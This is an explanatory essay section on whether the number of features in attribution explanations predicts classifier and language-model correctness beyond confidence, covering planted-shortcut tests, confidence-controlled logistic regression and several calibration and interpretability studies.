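The last change to the data is to plant a shortcut. A researcher might add a mark to 95% of the positive training examples and 5% of the negative ones, retrain the classifier, and test it on new inputs that receive the mark at random. A large drop in accuracy would show that the classifier relies on the mark. If the relation between count and confidence still looks as good as before, researchers can't use it to detect such shortcuts. The researcher should plant the shortcut both as a single feature and as several correlated ones, because correlated features can make one bad reason look like several, as the hospital classifier's six scanner measurements did.

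The planted mark also needs a control in which it is equally common in both classes. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that attributions follow how salient a feature is, rather than how informative it is for the task. If so, a conspicuous mark would attract attributions even if it were useless for telling the classes apart. The paper discusses a well-known case in which an attribution map for a classifier of cars and horses highlighted a photographer's watermark. Many people took this as proof that attribution methods can expose shortcuts, because the watermark was specific to one class, but the watermark's salience could also explain the result.

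Tasks designed to test explanations can give more encouraging results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used pictures containing a digit and a shape, with one network trained to predict the digit and another to predict the shape. The explanations for each network highlighted the object it was trained to predict.

### Holding confidence fixed

Every prediction already comes with a confidence score, so the feature count is a useful sign of correctness only if it adds information beyond what confidence provides. In an invented example, 1,000 predictions each have a confidence near 0.60 or 0.94 and a low or high feature count.

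| Confidence | Feature count | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Low | 300 | 180 | 60% |
| 0.60 | High | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 0.94 | Low | 150 | 141 | 94% |
| 0.94 | High | 450 | 423 | 94% |
| All | Low | 450 | 321 | 71.3% |
| All | High | 550 | 483 | 87.8% |

Across all predictions, those with high feature counts are correct 16.5 percentage points more often. Within each level of confidence, accuracy does not depend on the count. The overall gap appears only because predictions with high counts make up 75% of the confident predictions and 25% of the doubtful ones.

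With real data, confidence takes many values, and a logistic regression can do the same job:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})}=\beta_0+\beta_1\ln\frac{c}{1-c}+\beta_2 n+\beta_3\ln L+\gamma_k$$

Here $c$ is the confidence, $n$ the feature count, $L$ the length of the input and $\gamma_k$ an adjustment for the predicted class $k$. The coefficient $\beta_2$ measures how much the count adds once the other terms are in the model. In the example, if we leave out length and class and set $n$ to 1 for high counts and 0 for low ones, the best fit is $\beta_0=0$, $\beta_1=1$ and $\beta_2=0$. If we also leave out confidence, $\beta_2$ is 1.06, so a high count appears to multiply the odds of a correct prediction by 2.9.

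The count may still be useful when the estimate of $\beta_2$ is zero. Even with 1,000 predictions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.40 to 0.40. If predictions with low counts and a confidence of 0.60 are correct 60% of the time, those with high counts and the same confidence could be correct 50% to 69% of the time. The explanation can also be correct when the coefficient is zero, because exact attributions on the logit scale can produce a count that merely repeats the confidence.

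A nonzero coefficient can be an artefact of how the researcher measures confidence. Suppose a band covers confidences from 0.5 to 0.7, and predictions with low counts average 0.55 while those with high counts average 0.65. If the classifier is well calibrated, the high-count predictions will be correct 10 percentage points more often. This gap comes from the difference in confidence, which the band is too wide to control for, and the count adds no information. Using each prediction's exact confidence avoids this problem, although the regression may need a curved term if the classifier is badly calibrated.

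A single confidence score may also leave out useful information about uncertainty for language models and classifiers with many classes. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) calculates six measures from a language model's output probabilities, including the average entropy, the lowest probability of any top-ranked token and the average gap between the two most likely tokens. A feature count might predict errors only because it correlates with one of these measures, so the regression should include several.

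The coefficient can also be negative, when predictions with more features are less likely to be correct at the same confidence. The naive Bayes classifier described earlier assigns a confidence of 0.964 to an input with three copies of a cue, but such predictions are correct only 75% of the time. It also assigns 0.964 to an input with one cue that is 27 times as likely in one class as in the other, and those predictions are correct 96.4% of the time.

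If $\beta_2$ is positive with and without these controls, and including the count improves predictions on data not used to fit the regression, the count contains information about correctness beyond confidence. This result would apply only to the classifier, explanation method, counting rule and data source tested. It would not show that the explanation is faithful or that the listed features are good reasons.

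*Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) describes a case where this test would be useful. Two networks' attributions sat on the tumour when they classified brain scans confidently and correctly, but tended to scatter across the image or miss the tumour entirely when they were wrong. The wrong cases also had high entropy, which the system already uses to set doubtful scans aside, so the scatter might not add any information about which predictions are wrong.

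### Predicting errors from attributions

Several researchers have tested whether explanations can improve on confidence, mostly using properties other than the feature count. In *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, Ye and Durrett (2021) trained a second classifier, called a calibrator, to judge whether predictions by the language model RoBERTa were correct. They had trained RoBERTa on one dataset and then used it on others, where it made many mistakes.

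The calibrator learned from 500 examples. It received the model's probabilities, information about the kinds of words in the input, and the total attribution for words of each kind, such as all proper nouns in the question. The table shows how often it judged correctly with LIME attributions.

| Dataset | Confidence alone | Probabilities and kinds of words | With attributions added |
|---|---|---|---|
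| SQuAD-Adversarial | 62.6% | 63.6% | 70.3% |
| TriviaQA | 67.0% | 71.2% | 72.0% |
| HotpotQA | 63.1% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| QNLI | 50.5% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| MRPC | 57.0% | 71.8% | 73.6% |

On SQuAD-Adversarial, a set of questions about paragraphs with a misleading sentence added, the attributions improved accuracy by 6.7 percentage points. On the other datasets they added 0.8 to 1.8 points, and most of the gain over using confidence alone came from information available without an explanation. QNLI and MRPC also have only two possible labels, so recognizing a wrong prediction is the same as finding the right label, and the calibrator may have learned to do the task itself.

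On SQuAD-Adversarial, the most important input to Ye and Durrett's calibrator was the attribution of proper nouns in the question; they did not use feature counts. The misleading sentences in that dataset typically contain the wrong names, so a model that relies on the names in the question is more likely to be right. This reason is specific to the dataset. Calibrators transferred between TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but did not transfer well between either of these and SQuAD-Adversarial.

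In a follow-up study, *CATfOOD*, Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023) gave RoBERTa extra training on altered questions written by larger language models. They report that the resulting models were easier to calibrate and that the models' attributions had much lower entropy, which corresponds to a smaller effective number of features. They conclude that calibrators work better with concise explanations.

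But this compares a few models, not the individual predictions of one model. The models were also trained differently, which improved calibration by about 5% on average even when the calibrator used only confidence. The retrained models' explanations were not all more concise by another measure. Sachdeva and colleagues kept only the words with the highest attributions and measured how well the model's confidence held up. With SHAP, the score (higher is better) was 0.51 for the original model, 0.56 for one retrained model and 0.48 for another.

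### Using attributions during training

Li, Hu and Chen (2022), in *Calibration Meets Explanation*, changed the training of the classifier itself. They reasoned that a model without strong evidence for any class should have low attributions and low confidence. For each text $x$, they multiply the confidence $c$ by the size of the vector of attributions $a$, and penalize the model when the result is greater for a wrong prediction than for a correct one:

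$$t(x)=c\,\lVert a\rVert_2,\qquad \text{penalty}=\sum_{i\text{ wrong},\;j\text{ correct}}\max\bigl(0,\;t(x_i)-t(x_j)\bigr)^2$$

The tests used BERT and RoBERTa on three pairs of datasets. The models were trained on the first dataset in each pair, and the second provided unfamiliar test data. The table gives BERT's expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

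| Dataset | Ordinary training | With the penalty | Ordinary training, temperature scaling | With the penalty, temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.54 | 1.11 | 1.14 | 0.64 |
| MNLI (unfamiliar) | 7.09 | 2.65 | 3.61 | 1.59 |
| QQP | 2.71 | 1.66 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| TPPDB (unfamiliar) | 8.51 | 7.77 | 7.15 | 1.59 |
| SWAG | 2.49 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| HellaSWAG (unfamiliar) | 12.62 | 11.64 | 12.83 | 2.11 |

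The penalty reduced the error on every dataset, and test accuracy changed little. RoBERTa's results were similar, except that its error on QQP after temperature scaling rose from 0.88 to 1.16. Part of the improvement may come from the confidence term, since discouraging confidence in wrong predictions should reduce overconfidence even without attributions.

Li and colleagues first rescale each text's attributions to add up to 1, so the size of the vector depends on how concentrated they are. It is 1 if one word has all the attribution and 0.35 if eight words share it equally. The attribution term therefore does not reward long explanations. For texts of equal length and equal confidence, the penalty encourages more concentrated attributions on correct predictions than on wrong ones.

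### Comparing two models' explanations

In *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026) asked Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model, to predict which of 300 hospital patients had acute kidney injury and to list its five most important features. They compared each list with the top five SHAP features of a boosted-tree classifier trained on similar patients.

Given four worked examples, the language model was correct 68.3% of the time, but its stated confidence was about 0.94 for nearly everyone. This confidence was almost useless for telling correct predictions from wrong ones, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.533. A logistic regression calibrator reached 0.551, and a boosted-tree calibrator reached 0.710.

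Both calibrators used the disagreement between the two lists, but they also used the tree classifier's confidence, so the gain may not come from the explanations. The feature count can't have contributed, because every list had five features.

### Signals inside language models

In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a form of the confidence control to study units inside two language models. They sorted about 7,000 multiple-choice questions by whether the model's answer was correct and by the entropy of the answer probabilities, and kept only the most and least certain quarters. They then looked for sparse autoencoder units that were more active for confident wrong answers than for confident correct ones.

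Llama-3.1-8B had 255 such units with no significant link to uncertainty and 102 that were also linked to it. Three of the 102 predicted correctness with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.79. The model could raise its accuracy from 62% to 81% by answering only the 53% of questions that, based on these three units, it seemed most likely to get right. But these units also track uncertainty, so the result does not show how much they add to confidence.

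The units' categories depended heavily on the width of the confidence bands. When Patel and colleagues instead split all the questions at the median entropy, only 7.5% of the 255 units stayed in their category, and most of the others became linked to uncertainty as well. The study also concerns which units are active, not how many.

Cho and colleagues also looked for individual units related to correctness, in GPT-2. Only 307 of 24,576 units correlated significantly with correctness, and none explained as much as 6% of the variance. Simple classifiers that directly used the network's activations explained more than 35%.

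One study does include a count. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) traced which internal units of Llama 3.1 8B contributed to each step of its reasoning. They recorded the number, activations and connections of the most influential units, along with the probability and entropy of the output. They then used a classifier to detect wrong steps from these properties. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for three kinds of problem.

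| Problems | Best measure based on outputs | Zhao and colleagues' classifier | Best result when trained on another kind of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| School maths word problems | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

The internal properties clearly helped, and the number of active units differed between correct and wrong steps on the word problems. How much this number contributed on its own is unclear, because Zhao and colleagues removed it only as part of a group that included the output's probability and entropy. Removing the group lowered the result for arithmetic from 0.92 to 0.90. The patterns also transferred poorly, so a count that indicates errors in one kind of problem may not do so in another.

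In one arithmetic problem, which unit was active mattered more than how many were. The model had to calculate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) but multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the last 7. Zhao and colleagues traced the mistake to an unusually active unit associated with multiplication. When they set that unit to zero and let the model continue, it finished the addition before multiplying and reached the correct answer, 147.
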